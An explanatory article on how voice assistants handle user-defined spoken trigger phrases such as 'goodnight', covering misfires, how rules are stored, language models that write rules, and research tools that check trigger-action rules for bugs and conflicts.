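# Spoken Trigger Phrases That Users Define, and How an Assistant Decides Whether to Act on Them

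## What a user-defined trigger phrase is and how it can misfire

Voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa, Google's Gemini for Home and Apple's Siri let people choose a phrase that triggers one or more actions. For example, a user might say, "When I say goodnight, lock the doors, turn off the lights and arm the alarm", and from then on "goodnight" should do all three. The word has that meaning only because someone in the household set it up.

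The stored instruction is a rule that pairs a trigger phrase with an action, in this case a bundle of three. The trigger phrase is the wording the user has taught the assistant to treat as the signal. Writing if-then rules for devices or online services is called trigger-action programming, and each maker uses its own terms for it. Amazon calls its rules "routines". Amazon's *About Custom Triggers for Routines* defines a trigger as an occurrence on which customers can build a routine, and lists spoken phrases as one kind, along with sunrise, someone's arrival at home and the sound of snoring. Google calls its rules "automations", and its *Supported automation starters, conditions and actions* says they consist of starters, optional conditions and actions. Apple calls its rules "shortcuts", and the name of the shortcut is also the trigger phrase.

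A spoken phrase is harder to use as a trigger than the others on that list because people also say it for other reasons. Sunrise happens once a day, whether or not anyone mentions it. But people say "goodnight" to children, partners and guests, and repeat it when they tell a story, as they did long before they taught the word to an assistant.

### Teaching and execution

The user teaches the assistant a rule once, and the assistant has to carry it out later. During teaching, the user is thinking about the rule and can correct a misunderstanding. For example, the "Help me create" feature in the Google Home app turns a typed or spoken description into an automation, and the user can review and edit the starters, conditions and actions before saving it. When someone later says the trigger phrase, they may not be thinking about the rule. They may be half asleep, or may be a visitor who has never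 heard of it.

Little information carries over from the moment a user defines a trigger phrase to the moment the assistant hears it. Amazon's *Pre-Built Routine Primitives*, a specification for developers who offer ready-made Alexa routines, defines the record of a phrase trigger as a type, a version number, a list of candidate phrases and a language setting. The record has no field for who is speaking, to whom, or in what tone. The example rule begins "When I say", but a record like this one doesn't store who "I" is. Alexa users can specify the speaker in their own routines. Amazon's *Create an Alexa Routine in the Alexa App* describes routines that start only when Alexa recognises a particular person, by Voice ID, saying the phrase.

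When an assistant runs a routine, it also fills in details left open during teaching. In Amazon's format, a routine that starts at a set time reads out the weather on the device where the user agreed to the routine. If a phrase starts the routine, the device the user spoke to reads out the forecast.

### From the utterance to the locked door

Before an assistant acts on an utterance, it has to capture the audio, transcribe it, match the text to a rule and decide to act. Each of these steps can fail on its own.

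All three makers require the user to activate the assistant before saying a custom phrase, usually with a wake word, the fixed word or phrase that makes a device start listening for a command. Lifehacker Australia advises Alexa users to leave "Alexa" out of their custom phrase because the app adds it automatically. Google's voice starter is a command that begins with "Hey Google" or "OK Google". Apple's *Use Siri to run shortcuts with your voice* tells the user to activate Siri and then say the shortcut's name. So the owner of the example rule would say "Alexa, goodnight", and a "goodnight" said across the landing without the wake word would normally not trigger it.

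Requiring a wake word is a strong filter, but an imperfect one. A device can mistake other speech for its wake word or miss the real one. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home voice assistant* describes a sensitivity setting for "Hey Google", and changing it presumably reduces one of these errors while increasing the other. The same page describes Continued Conversation, an optional setting that keeps the device listening for a few seconds after an answer so that the user can go on without repeating "Hey Google". If someone using this setting asks for tomorrow's weather and says goodnight to a partner right after the forecast, the device is still listening and hears "goodnight" without a wake word before it. A device that listened continuously could hear the word this way at any time of day.

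Speech recognition then turns the sound into text, and it can get the words wrong. Even when the words are right, a plain transcript leaves out who spoke, how they sounded and whether the voice came from a person or a loudspeaker.

Next the system compares the text with the stored phrases. It either requires the same words (literal matching) or uses a model to check whether the utterance means the same thing (matching by meaning). At this step, a user's phrase can conflict with a built-in command. Apple warns that if somebody names a shortcut "What time is it?", Siri runs the shortcut instead of the standard command.

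Acting on a matched phrase can be a mistake, because the speaker may not have meant it as a command or the moment may be wrong for the action. The checks that assistant makers document mostly address timing and circumstances rather than the speaker's intent. For example, Google checks an automation's conditions, such as whether anyone is home, each time the automation starts. Siri asks the user to unlock a locked device before continuing with a shortcut that opens an app.

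The action can also fail even when the assistant understood the phrase, for example because a door's bolt is jammed. In newer assistants, a single language model may do the matching and the deciding together. Distinguishing the steps is still useful when something misfires, because the fix depends on which step failed, and a better speech recogniser will not help with a jammed bolt.

### The four outcomes

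A user can say the same word in the same voice as a command one evening and as a farewell the next, so whether it is an error for the assistant to act on it depends on what the user meant.

| | The user meant to start the action | The user did not mean to start it |
|---|---|---|
| **The action runs** | Correct firing | False firing |
| **The action does not run** | Missed firing | Correct silence |

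Correct silence is by far the most common outcome in any home where people talk, and nobody notices it. The two errors have different consequences under the example rule. A false firing locks out anyone still on the way home and arms an alarm that person could set off. A missed firing leaves the front door unlocked all night, and the user, already in bed, may not find out until morning. Either error matters little for the lights, so one rule can contain actions with very different stakes. The actions also differ in how easily a household can reverse them. When Google (2026) added arming a security system to its list of actions in January, it noted in the release notes that disarming was not yet available. A second automation could turn the lights back on but could not disarm the alarm.

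An automation can fail to start even in what seems the easiest case, when the user says the wake phrase and the automation's exact name. In March 2026 Google announced that "Ok Google, Party time" would "more reliably" set off an automation that the user had named "party time", so the phrase had not always worked before. Google gave no failure rate, so the announcement shows only that the problem existed and was worth fixing.

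### Six things somebody might say later

Suppose the household has taught its assistant the goodnight rule, and the following utterances get past the first step through a follow-up window, a false wake or continuous listening.

- "Goodnight." The words equal the stored phrase, and the doubt is about the addressee. Said to the assistant on the way to bed, this is the command. Said to a partner who is going up early, it is a farewell, and the speaker may want the lights on for another two hours.
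- "Night, everyone." This is a problem of wording. The phrase is not the stored one, though a tired person could easily use it as the signal. "Everyone" suggests an audience of people, which does not rule out that the speaker also expects the doors to lock.
- "Did you say goodnight to Grandma?" The speaker mentions the phrase, that is, talks about saying it, and does not use it as a command. The right response is silence, although the trigger phrase is there word for word.
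- A television character says "Goodnight." The addressee is another character, and nobody in the house has spoken. In a transcript this is identical to the first utterance. No later step can tell them apart unless the system has kept something besides the words, such as the sound itself or the fact that the television is on.
- "Don't do goodnight yet, Sam is still out." The ambiguity here comes from negation. The speaker is very probably addressing the assistant, and "goodnight" serves as the name of the rule. Plain silence would avoid the worst mistake but would not quite be enough, since the speaker wants the assistant to hold off for now, and "yet" implies that the doors should lock later.
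- "Good light in here." The difficulty is sound. One consonant separates "good light" from "goodnight", and a recogniser that gets it wrong hands a perfect match to the next step.

These kinds of misfire overlap, and a simple fix for one tends to leave another unsolved. A system that looked for "goodnight" anywhere in the transcript would fire on four of the six examples, including the one in which the speaker forbids it. Requiring the whole utterance to match the phrase would prevent the question about Grandma and the request to wait from triggering anything, but the television could still trigger the action and "Night, everyone" still would not.

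Even if an assistant hears "Good light in here" correctly, it may still have to work out whether the remark is a request. Alexa+, the version of Amazon's assistant that runs on a large language model, also acts on general remarks about the home. Amazon's *Controlling Your Smart Home with Alexa+* gives the example "It's dark in this room", after which Alexa adjusts the lighting. "Good light in here" calls for no adjustment, but it is also an observation about the light. An assistant that treats some observations as requests cannot dismiss an utterance just because it is phrased as an observation.

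### What the products allow in late 2026

Alexa users choose the phrase themselves. A custom routine used to have a single phrase, but since 2021 it can have up to seven, according to the trade-press report *Alexa Routines Add Alternative Phrase Triggers*. For example, a morning routine could start with "Alexa, good morning", "Alexa, the sun's up" or "Alexa, breakfast time". Lifehacker Australia gives the same number. Amazon's *Change What Triggers Your Alexa Routine* explains how to replace a phrase in the app and mentions no limit. Extra phrases allow for different wordings, so the owner of the goodnight rule could add "night, everyone". They don't solve the problem with the television, and each one is another phrase that people might say without meaning to start the routine.

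Amazon advertises that Alexa+ customers can create routines entirely by voice. According to Amazon's *About Routines by Voice with Alexa+*, the user describes what should happen and when, and Alexa saves the routine in the app, then confirms it or reports errors. The example given is a routine for music and bedroom lights, scheduled for seven on weekdays. Bonnett (2026), in *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On*, describes a routine very close to the goodnight rule. It locks the front door, turns off the lights and lowers the thermostat, but it is also triggered by the clock, at about ten in the evening. The nearest example of a spoken trigger is in CE Pro's *Amazon Unveils Alexa+ AI-Powered Smart Home Assistant*, where a spouse's voice saying "good morning" starts a routine. Phrase triggers and spoken set-up both exist, but these examples do not show a user teaching a trigger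 phrase aloud, and Amazon's instructions for changing a phrase still have the user type it.

Google's equivalent is an automation with a "Hey Google" starter. At the start of early access, *100 things to try with the new Gemini for Home voice assistant* (Alexander, 2025) noted that creating automations by voice requires a paid Google Home Premium subscription. Google restricts the Help me create feature to adult administrators of the home and warns that the results may affect everyone who lives there. For the goodnight rule, Google supports turning off lights and locking doors, except with smart locks that require a PIN code. Arming the alarm is not yet available through Help me create, so the user would have to add that action in the automation editor.

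In *Gemini for Home voice assistant*, Google promises "No memorized phrases, no careful wording" after the wake phrase. That may suit a request to dim the lights, which an assistant can work out from ordinary English, but it cannot work out that "goodnight" includes the alarm unless somebody has told it. The product is still changing. Keverenge (2026), in *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats, and more*, reported on 25 November that the latest update had sped up common smart home commands and fixed bugs in follow-up commands.

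On Apple devices, a user can name a shortcut "Goodnight" and ask Siri to run it by that name. Users previously had to assemble a shortcut's actions by hand. iOS 27, released in mid-September 2026 with a new Siri (Christoffel, 2026, *Here are 100+ things Siri AI can do on your iPhone*), adds a feature called Describe a Shortcut. The user describes in ordinary language what the shortcut should do, and the app assembles and outlines the actions (MacRumors, *iOS 27 Makes the Shortcuts App Much Less Intimidating*). The user can then test the shortcut with a play button and describe changes. Apple has also moved automations, which start from events such as a time or an incoming notification, into the shortcuts themselves (in-app text quoted by Cassinelli, *What's New in Shortcuts in iOS 27 Beta 5*). The same actions can therefore start when someone says the shortcut's name or when an event occurs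 without anyone speaking.

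## Turning what the user said into a stored rule

The full goodnight rule lists three actions. A user in a hurry might shorten it to "When I say goodnight, turn everything off". A partner or flatmate would know roughly what to do, but an assistant has to store a more exact rule, and the sentence gives very few of the details it needs.

"Everything" leaves the most unspecified. Taken literally, it includes the fridge, the router, the baby monitor and the alarm, which the longer version of the rule switches on. The user probably means the lights and the television, and possibly the heating, and has not mentioned the doors.

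The first half of the sentence is no more precise. "Goodnight" could mean only that word, or also "night-night" and "I'm off to bed". "I" refers to the speaker, but a couple who share a bedroom probably want the rule to work for both of them. The user presumably means a goodnight addressed to the assistant, but doesn't say so because a human listener would assume it. "When" suggests every night, but someone with a guest on the sofa might want the rule for one evening only. The sentence also sets no time of day, so the rule could run at two in the afternoon, when a parent puts a toddler down for a nap.

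### The fields a rule needs

Existing rule formats cover parts of this. *Making the Intelligent Home Smart* (Wang and Littman) lists what the original rules on IFTTT, a web service for linking devices and online accounts, could not express: what happens when a rule ends, how long a trigger or an action lasts, how many times the rule runs, and combinations of triggers. *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (Chan, Gharat and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat assistant for home reminders that saves nothing until it has both what to remind the user of and when. It also has fields for the date and for repetition. *Bridging the gap between natural user expression with complex automation programming* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes AwareAuto, in which a language model writes the rules. Its format has a slot for the rule's name, and by default a named rule runs when the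 user says that name.

Neither the reminder format nor AwareAuto's records whom the user has to be talking to, or how far the wording may stray from the original. A rule that starts from a door sensor needs neither. A spoken trigger needs both, and with them the goodnight rule might look like this:

| Field | Value for the goodnight rule | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger phrase | "Goodnight" | The user's sentence |
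| Permitted variation | That word only, plus any alternatives the user adds | Default |
| Speaker | Any adult in the household | Default or question |
| Addressee | The assistant | Default |
| Conditions | Between 9 pm and 4 am | Default or question |
| Actions | Turn off all lights and the television | The system's reading of "everything" |
| Exceptions | Fridge, router and baby monitor stay on | The system's reading of "everything" |
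| Repetition | Every time | The word "when" |
| End | None until someone deletes the rule | Default |
| Original wording | "When I say goodnight, turn everything off" | The user's sentence |

The user's sentence fills the first and last rows and gives hints for three more. The system has to guess the rest, and a designer has to decide which guesses it may make without telling the user. In the first version of the reminder assistant that Chan and colleagues built, the component that filled in the fields defaulted to "today" and "once" when it found no details. Those defaults are sensible for a reminder to buy milk, but with them, saying "goodnight" would turn off the lights tonight and do nothing tomorrow.

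Keeping the original wording takes almost no space, and it gives anyone who later repairs the rule something to check the other rows against.

### Events and states

The table puts the phrase and the hours in separate rows because saying "goodnight" is an event, which happens at a moment, while night is a state, which lasts. *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development* (Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues, 2022) keeps the two apart by writing rules in this form: WHEN an event happens, WHILE a set of states holds, THEN do a list of actions. The form is adapted from the event-condition-action rules that programmers use to control databases. When the event happens, the system checks whether every state is true and, if so, runs the actions in order. The WHILE part can be empty. If the system took "it is after nine" as the event in the goodnight rule, the house would go dark at nine whether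 or not anyone had spoken.

A sensor often reports only the current state, so the system has to infer the event. Chan and colleagues give the code, run at fixed intervals, for a reminder that should appear when someone opens the front door while the stove is on. The door sensor reports only "open" or "closed", so the code stores the previous reading and responds only if the door was closed then and is open now. For the stove, it checks whether the power is on. Without the previous door reading, the condition would stay true at every check until someone shut the door.

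Ordinary conjunctions can hide whether a trigger is an event or a state. In *Language and Temporal Aspects* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2023), Italian speakers with no programming experience built triggers for 24 everyday scenarios, half of which called for an event and half for a state. They chose from a menu of five conjunctions and three verb forms, thinking aloud as they did so. The researchers analysed the comments of 11 people. "As soon as" made them picture an instant, especially with "starts to", and "while" made them picture a stretch of time. "If" and "when" did neither reliably. One participant said that "when" Carlo speaks means as soon as he starts, but that "when it rains" means something prolonged. Another placed "when the alarm clock rings" somewhere "in the middle".

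In one scenario, "Going to bed safely", the system should switch on the alarm as someone goes to sleep, which is similar to the goodnight rule. A participant remarked that "if" followed by "sleep" sounds like something long, but the alarm should switch on at once. "As long as" drew attention to the end of the state, and some participants then assumed that the action would reverse itself, for instance that noise cancellation would switch off once the dog stopped barking. A user who hears "as long as" may therefore expect an undo step that isn't in the stored rule.

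Eleven people's comments may explain the confusion, but they are too few to show how common it is. *Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* (Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro, 2025) reports a follow-up study with 85 non-programmers. Andrao's doctoral thesis, *Language and Mental Models in Trigger-Action Programming* (2025), gives the full figures. Participants first chose the better of two rules that differed only in the conjunction. For events, they preferred "when" to "if" in 63% of choices with a plain verb ("it rains") and in 75% with "it starts to rain". They then read single rules with plain verbs and classified each trigger as momentary or prolonged.

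| What the scenario called for | Conjunction in the rule | Correct classifications |
|---|---|---|
| Event | as soon as | 93.8% |
| Event | if | 64.0% |
| Event | when | 42.8% |
| State | while | 95.1% |
| State | as long as | 92.8% |
| State | if | 50.0% |

Guessing would be right 50% of the time. "If" did not help people with states, and "when", the word they had preferred for events, misled them more than half the time.

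This seems to conflict with an earlier study, in which Zancanaro and colleagues gave 30 students short sets of smart-home rules and asked what would happen in a given situation. The students answered 79% of the questions correctly when the rules used WHEN and WHILE, and 64% when they used IF. But they had read a tutorial on the notation, and the materials marked events and states in different colours. "When" probably works as a label in a notation that someone has explained, but not as an ordinary word.

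The same experiment tested whether it helps to explain how the system runs its rules. Half the students learned that the system goes through its rules in a repeating cycle, so a rule that depends on a lasting state can fire repeatedly. They scored 76% and the rest scored 68%, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanation made a statistically significant difference only for faulty rules written with IF, where 7 of 15 students who had the explanation found the right answer, compared with 2 of 15 who had not. It may also have distracted students from what a rule needs in order to run, since the only four who misunderstood this were in the group that had learned about the cycle. Better wording looks like an easier remedy than explaining the cycle.

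All three studies used written rules, mostly about weather, devices and people's movements, and the two by Andrao, Treccani and Zancanaro were in Italian. A spoken phrase is over in a second, so few users would mistake "I say goodnight" for a state. Ambiguity is more likely to come from the rest of the rule. "When I say goodnight and Sam is home, lock the doors" could mean that the assistant should lock the doors only if Sam is home at that moment, or that it should wait for Sam to arrive and lock them then. On the first reading, the doors stay unlocked all night if Sam comes home late. The action can be ambiguous too, since "lock the doors" might mean locking them once or locking them again if someone opens one later that night.

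Andrao and colleagues advise designers to store events and states as separate entities, even when one sensor supplies both. The user can keep saying "when", but the system has to decide whether the user meant an event or a state, record that, and use a clearer conjunction when it repeats the rule.

### Teaching a command through conversation

Researchers were building assistants that learn commands in conversation well before large language models. *Instructable Intelligent Personal Agent* (Azaria, Krishnamurthy and Mitchell, 2016) presented the Learning by Instruction Agent (LIA), which handled email. Users typed to LIA, though the researchers had speech in mind for the future.

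LIA tries to translate each sentence into a small program made from a set of 45 built-in functions, such as sending an email or filling in its subject line. If it can't, it offers to let the user teach it the command. It asks what to do first, carries out the user's answer immediately, and asks for the next step, so the user can see whether LIA interpreted each step correctly. When the user ends the lesson, LIA joins the steps into one program and stores it under the command it couldn't translate. For example, a user could teach it that "go" means moving to the next email and reading it out.

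LIA then generalises from that single lesson. Suppose the command was "forward to Charlie", and one of the steps put Charlie's address in the recipient field. LIA looks for parts of the command that also appear in the program, finds "Charlie", and replaces it with a blank. It then retrains its parser, the component that translates sentences into programs, so that "forward to Bob" works too. In a household, the same method could extend "movie time in the den" to "movie time in the bedroom". "Goodnight" contains nothing that also appears in its list of actions, so the method would leave it unchanged, which suits a word the user has chosen as a signal.

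In the user study, Azaria and colleagues found that people taught LIA new commands of their own accord and finished their email tasks significantly faster as a result.

By 2018 LIA could also learn rules with conditions, such as setting the alarm half an hour earlier whenever it snows at night. *LIA* (Labutov, Srivastava and Mitchell, 2018) describes a version for Android phones that accepts text or voice. If the assistant cannot interpret the condition, it asks about only that part. It also asks about outcomes the user has overlooked. When told to check for a free slot at two o'clock, for example, it asks what to do if there isn't one. For the goodnight rule, it would ask what to do if the back door is open when it's time to lock it.

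Labutov and colleagues admit that LIA might not recognise a taught command in different words, which matters for trigger phrases. A user who had taught it "forward to Charlie" could not count on it to understand "pass this on to Charlie". LIA offered to start a lesson whenever it failed to understand a command, but an assistant that already answers "goodnight" with a pleasantry would never offer one for that phrase. LIA also had a separate built-in function for starting a lesson. Trigger phrases need a similar function, which the user can start by saying "When I say".

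Amazon added a narrower form of this teaching to Alexa in 2020. If a user asked for a lighting mode that Alexa didn't recognize, such as "reading mode", Alexa could ask what it meant and store the answer. The user was defining one unknown term in a request that Alexa could otherwise interpret, whereas a phrase like "goodnight" has to stand for the whole request.

### Language models that write the rule

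LIA needed a grammar and a lesson of several steps, but a language model can often write the whole rule from one untidy sentence. AwareAuto does this in two passes. The system first puts together a short description of the time, the temperature, where the user is sitting, what the user is pointing at and the words spoken. From this, the model writes a rule in plain language and marks each trigger as an event or a state. In the second pass, it turns that rule into instructions for the devices in the room. Separating the passes lets a user see whether a mistake is in the rule's logic or in its link to a device.

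Shi and colleagues quote a request much like the goodnight rule. The user asks for a "sleep mode" that turns off every device except the air conditioning, says it should start when they lie on the couch, and then takes that last part back. A system that kept every clause would turn off the devices whenever the user lay on the couch, even to read. AwareAuto has to drop the couch trigger and keep the name "sleep mode", which then starts the rule by default.

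AwareAuto produced a correct, working rule for 91.7% of 205 spoken and gestured requests. The researchers had used the same requests to decide what the system should handle, so this figure may overstate its accuracy. In a live test, ten people created 50 complicated rules in a virtual living room. AwareAuto got 38 right at the first attempt, 48 within three rounds of correction, and the other two within five. After it misinterpreted a request, the person who made it spoke less ambiguously for the rest of the session.

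The reminder assistant of Chan and colleagues asks for missing details in a typed chat, repeats the reminder back, waits for the user to confirm it, and then has a model write the code. In the first study, 40 people wrote 233 usable reminders, some of their own choosing and some for set situations such as food forgotten in the microwave. The code did what the user wanted in 45.5% of cases. The researchers then changed the questions, the information in the prompts and the order of the steps. Ten new people wrote 60 reminders with the redesigned assistant, and the code did what they wanted in 76.7% of cases. However, the researchers had also replaced GPT-4o with newer models, including GPT-5 for the chat and the code, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the redesign.

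The average also doesn't show that the success rate for taking supplements after dinner fell from about 70% to 4 out of 9. The system sometimes took "after dinner" to mean after eating anything, or even to mean entering the dining room. Nine cases are too few to prove that the redesign made things worse, but the error resembles others in both projects. When a participant asked for a reminder on getting home from work, the assistant sometimes dropped "from work". AwareAuto turned "when I sleep on the sofa at noon" into a rule about sleeping on the sofa at any hour.

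In each case, the model preserved the general meaning but dropped a word that narrowed the trigger. A user who tests the rule is unlikely to notice, because it still works on the occasion they had in mind. For example, if "when I say goodnight after ten" lost the words "after ten", the rule would still work at bedtime, but it would also turn off the lights when the user said goodnight at nap time.

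### What to settle before saving

Repeating the rule to the user doesn't catch every error. In Chan and colleagues' first study, users approved the assistant's summary of the conversation before any code existed, yet more than half of the reminders ended in faulty code. AwareAuto has a milder version of the same problem. It shows users the plain-language rule from its first pass, but some of its errors arise in the second, as when the model treated applause as a finger snap.

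A read-back is therefore more useful if the system composes it from the stored fields. For the goodnight rule, the system might say, "As soon as an adult says 'goodnight' to me between nine and four, I'll turn off all the lights and the television, every night." If the hours were missing from the stored rule, they would be missing from the read-back too, and the user could notice. Reading out all ten rows would take too long, so a spoken version should favour the values that the system guessed over those that the user supplied.

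If a gap remains, the assistant can ask about it. The redesigned reminder assistant asks only for the most important missing detail, then restates the reminder and finishes. The average conversation fell from 4.1 exchanges to 3.3, although the newer models may again account for some of the drop. For "turn everything off", the assistant should ask what "everything" includes, because homes differ too much for any default to be safe and a wrong guess could cut the power to a baby monitor.

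The form of the assistant's question influences the user's answer. The first version of the assistant asked whether a reminder was for "just this once, or every time", and Chan and colleagues found that people chose one of the two even when they wanted something more complicated. Asking "Just the lights and the television, or the heating as well?" carries the same risk, since a user who also wants the doors locked may pick an option and not mention the doors. An open question, such as "What should I turn off, and is there anything else I should do?", takes longer to answer but avoids this problem.

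It also matters when the assistant says that it cannot detect an event. The early version sometimes said so only after the user had confirmed the whole reminder, and many people then settled for a clock time. Someone who wanted a spoken trigger could likewise end up with a reminder scheduled for ten o'clock. In the redesign, the chat model's prompt listed the events that the home can detect, so the assistant could steer people towards something workable while they were still describing what they wanted.

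Neither a read-back nor a question shows the user where the trigger phrase stops working. The assistant could show this by giving one utterance that would start the rule and one that would not. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Shi and colleagues tried this, so its value is untested. Both examples should be close to the boundary. A user probably expects "Alexa, goodnight" to work, but may be surprised to learn that "Alexa, night-night" won't, and can add it immediately. "Did you say goodnight to Grandma?" shows that the assistant is supposed to ignore some sentences that contain the phrase. The system should run both examples through the same matching step it will use later and report the results. If a language model only predicts the results, the user may approve a boundary that the system doesn't follow.

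## Checking a new rule for bugs and conflicts

A rule that the assistant has stored exactly as the user meant it can still conflict with the household's other rules. Suppose someone says "goodnight" at eleven and the doors lock, but an older rule unlocks the front door whenever a family member comes home. When Sam arrives at midnight, the door unlocks and stays unlocked until somebody next says "goodnight". *Towards Usable Security Analysis Tools for Trigger-Action Programming* (McCall, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes the same problem with a rule triggered by the time instead of a phrase. Bob's door locks at seven and unlocks when he gets home. If he arrives at eight, he may wrongly assume that the seven o'clock rule will lock it again.

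Software could catch this before the assistant saves the goodnight rule. Professional programmers have such help, including editors that mark syntax errors and tools that run a program one step at a time. Zhang (2022) observes in *End-User Programming in Smart Homes with Trigger-Action Programs* that people who write rules for their homes had no such help.

Most research on these errors concerns rules that people build from menus, with sensors, clocks and online services as triggers. The findings also apply to rules with spoken triggers when the problem lies in a rule's conditions or actions, but they don't cover conflicts between trigger phrases.

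### Errors in if-then rules

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) identifies ten classes of bug. Some concern control flow (which rules run, and in what order), some concern timing, and some come from users' mistaken expectations. In an online study, 153 people were asked to predict what ready-made rules would do, half of which had a bug. For most of the ten classes, the bug made correct predictions harder. A user who approves a rule after hearing it read back is making the same kind of prediction, so a read-back offers little protection against these bugs.

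McCall and colleagues credit four of the patterns in their own survey to this study. With a spoken trigger, they could look like this:

- **Loop.** "Goodnight" turns on the bedroom heating. One existing rule opens the window when the room gets above 22 degrees, another closes it when the room drops below 18, and the window opens and closes until morning.
- **Opposite behaviours.** "Goodnight" turns off the porch light and locks the front door, but an older rule turns the porch light on whenever that door locks.
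- **Unpaired rule.** "Goodnight" turns off the heating, and no rule turns it back on.
- **Extended behaviour.** "Goodnight" closes the garage door, which takes twenty seconds, and arms the alarm at once. The moving door sets off the alarm.

A perfect speech recogniser would not prevent any of these.

*Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces to End User Error* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) collects nine types of error from earlier research and sorts them by how much software could do about each. Software can detect and block two of them outright. One is a rule that joins two events, such as "when I say goodnight and it turns eleven", which would run only if the user spoke at exactly eleven. The other is a rule made only of states, such as "if it is dark and the door is closed", which doesn't specify whether the action should happen once or repeatedly.

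Five more types of bug leave a visible pattern in the rules, but only the user knows whether the pattern is a mistake. These are actions that nothing reverses, rules that conflict, rules that trigger each other, leaks of private information, and untrusted sources that control a device. For example, if the goodnight rule also posts "gone to bed" to a family chat, software can detect that information is leaving the house, but not whether the user wanted the family to know.

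The remaining two types are omissions, which logic alone cannot detect because the rules are still consistent. Palekar and colleagues describe a rule that turns off the porch light at eleven. The user forgot to add "and I am home", and comes back late to a dark porch. Another user writes a rule that locks the front and back doors every night but forgets the basement door. The researchers suggest comparing a new rule with similar rules by other users, though they did not test this. An assistant might then point out that most people's bedtime rules lock every door.

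*Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-Based Smart Homes* (Nandi and Ernst, 2016) seems to contradict this. Its tool, TrigGen, found too few triggers in 80% of 96 rules that users had written for openHAB, an open-source home automation platform. However, TrigGen finds only missing triggers that a rule's own contents imply. If a rule depends on whether the door is closed, for example, the tool looks for a trigger for the door closing. It could not work out that the owner of the porch light was still at a party. Its suggestion could also be wrong for a spoken rule, because someone who says "goodnight, lock the door if it's closed" does not want the door to lock every time it closes.

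In January 2019, Palekar and colleagues tried the nine errors on eight platforms, including Alexa, Google Home and IFTTT. Only two smaller services, Stringify and SmartRules, actively prevented any errors, and the only errors they prevented were the two that software can block outright. Other platforms avoided some errors only because they lacked the feature involved. For example, Alexa could not combine triggers at the time, so users could not forget to add a second one. As assistants add support for conditions and multiple actions, users can leave out more parts of a rule.

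### How checkers find problems

*Charting the Attack Surface of Trigger-Action IoT Platforms* (Wang, Datta and colleagues, 2019) describes two rules that are harmless alone but dangerous together. One turns on the heater when the user says "Alexa, trigger heater", and the other opens the windows when the temperature goes above 30 degrees. With both in place, a burglar could get the windows open by turning on the heater.

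Their checker, iRuler, can find this connection even though the two rules have no device in common. It first splits every rule into a trigger, conditions and actions. It then adds a description of the home, including which room each device is in and what each command changes. Turning on a heater, for example, raises the temperature in its room a little with each time step. From this, iRuler builds a model of the home's possible states and the events that lead from one to another. In a process called model checking, it starts from each combination of device settings, follows the possible events for a limited number of steps, and looks for a state that reveals a problem.

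A temperature can take too many values for iRuler to try each one, so it treats the temperature as an unknown and collects the conditions along the path. A constraint solver then checks whether any value satisfies them all. If one rule on the path requires a temperature above 30 degrees and another requires one below 20 at the same moment, no value fits and iRuler can discard that path.

Wang and colleagues define six kinds of problem. Rules can reverse each other's actions, issue contrary commands in an unpredictable order, run in a loop or duplicate an action. They can also bypass another rule's condition, or block it so that the other rule's action never happens. A bypass could easily happen in a home where people teach rules by voice. Suppose a parent finds that "goodnight" turns off the lights at nap time and teaches the rule again, adding "only after nine". If the assistant saves this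 as a new rule and keeps the old one, the old rule will still turn off the lights at nap time.

To estimate how common such problems are, the researchers collected 315,393 published IFTTT rules and combined them into plausible sets based on how often people had installed each rule. They found at least one potential problem in 66% of the sets. These sets represent simulated households, and a potential problem may be something the owner wants. The researchers also had to infer from written descriptions which actions could set off which triggers, because the services on IFTTT do not publish their internal workings. A company that makes an assistant should have to guess less about its own devices.

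iRuler has only a simple model of time, and some bugs depend on delays. Yu and Liu (2021), in *TAPInspector*, found nine further types of problem by considering rules that run at the same time, rules that start late and actions that take a while to finish. They confirmed these on two commercial platforms. A checker needs this kind of timing information to catch the garage door that sets off the alarm.

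*Empowering End Users in Debugging Trigger-Action Rules* (Corno, De Russis and Monge Roffarello, 2019) presents EUDebug, which checks each rule as the user finishes writing it. EUDebug represents the rules as a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places to show what happens next. Each trigger and action has its own place. EUDebug puts a token on the new rule's trigger and moves it to the action, then on to any trigger that the action sets off. If several rules share a trigger, EUDebug copies the token so that all of them run.

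A path that leads back to its own start is a loop. EUDebug finds other problems by comparing the actions that the tokens reach, using a catalogue that groups actions by purpose. For instance, setting a thermostat to 25 degrees and setting it to "Home" both count as raising the temperature. Two actions on the same device are redundant if they have the same purpose and inconsistent if they don't. The user can also watch a step-by-step simulation of the rules.

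EUDebug ignores conditions, so it would presumably report a conflict between a goodnight rule for weekdays and another for weekends, even though the two never run on the same day.

AutoTap takes a different approach. Users describe what should always or never be true, and the system writes the rules. Zhang, He and colleagues (2019), in *AutoTap*, use the example of keeping a window closed in the rain. Most people would write "if it begins to rain, close the window", but somebody could still open the window during a shower. In AutoTap, the user specifies that the window should always be closed while it is raining. The system translates this into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time:

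G(weather.raining → window.closed)

The G means "at every moment", and the arrow means "if the left side is true, so is the right side". AutoTap needs two rules to guarantee the property. One closes an open window when rain begins, and the other closes the window if it opens while rain is falling.

AutoTap finds these rules by mapping the states of the relevant devices and the events that change them. It marks every event that would take the home from an allowed state into a forbidden one, then looks for an action that would immediately return the home to an allowed state. It does not interfere with other events, so it would not keep the window shut on a dry day. It also separates events that the system controls from events that it can only detect, such as rain. A spoken phrase is in the second group, because the assistant can respond to "goodnight" but cannot stop anyone from saying it.

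The goodnight phrase could start a night mode, and the user could require the front door to be locked while that mode is on. This would settle whether "lock the doors" means once or all night. But it would also relock the door as soon as it unlocked for Sam, possibly before Sam could open it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that users can write properties that do not match what they want. AutoTap also has a template for time limits, and a rule that the door should never stay unlocked for more than two minutes would let Sam in.

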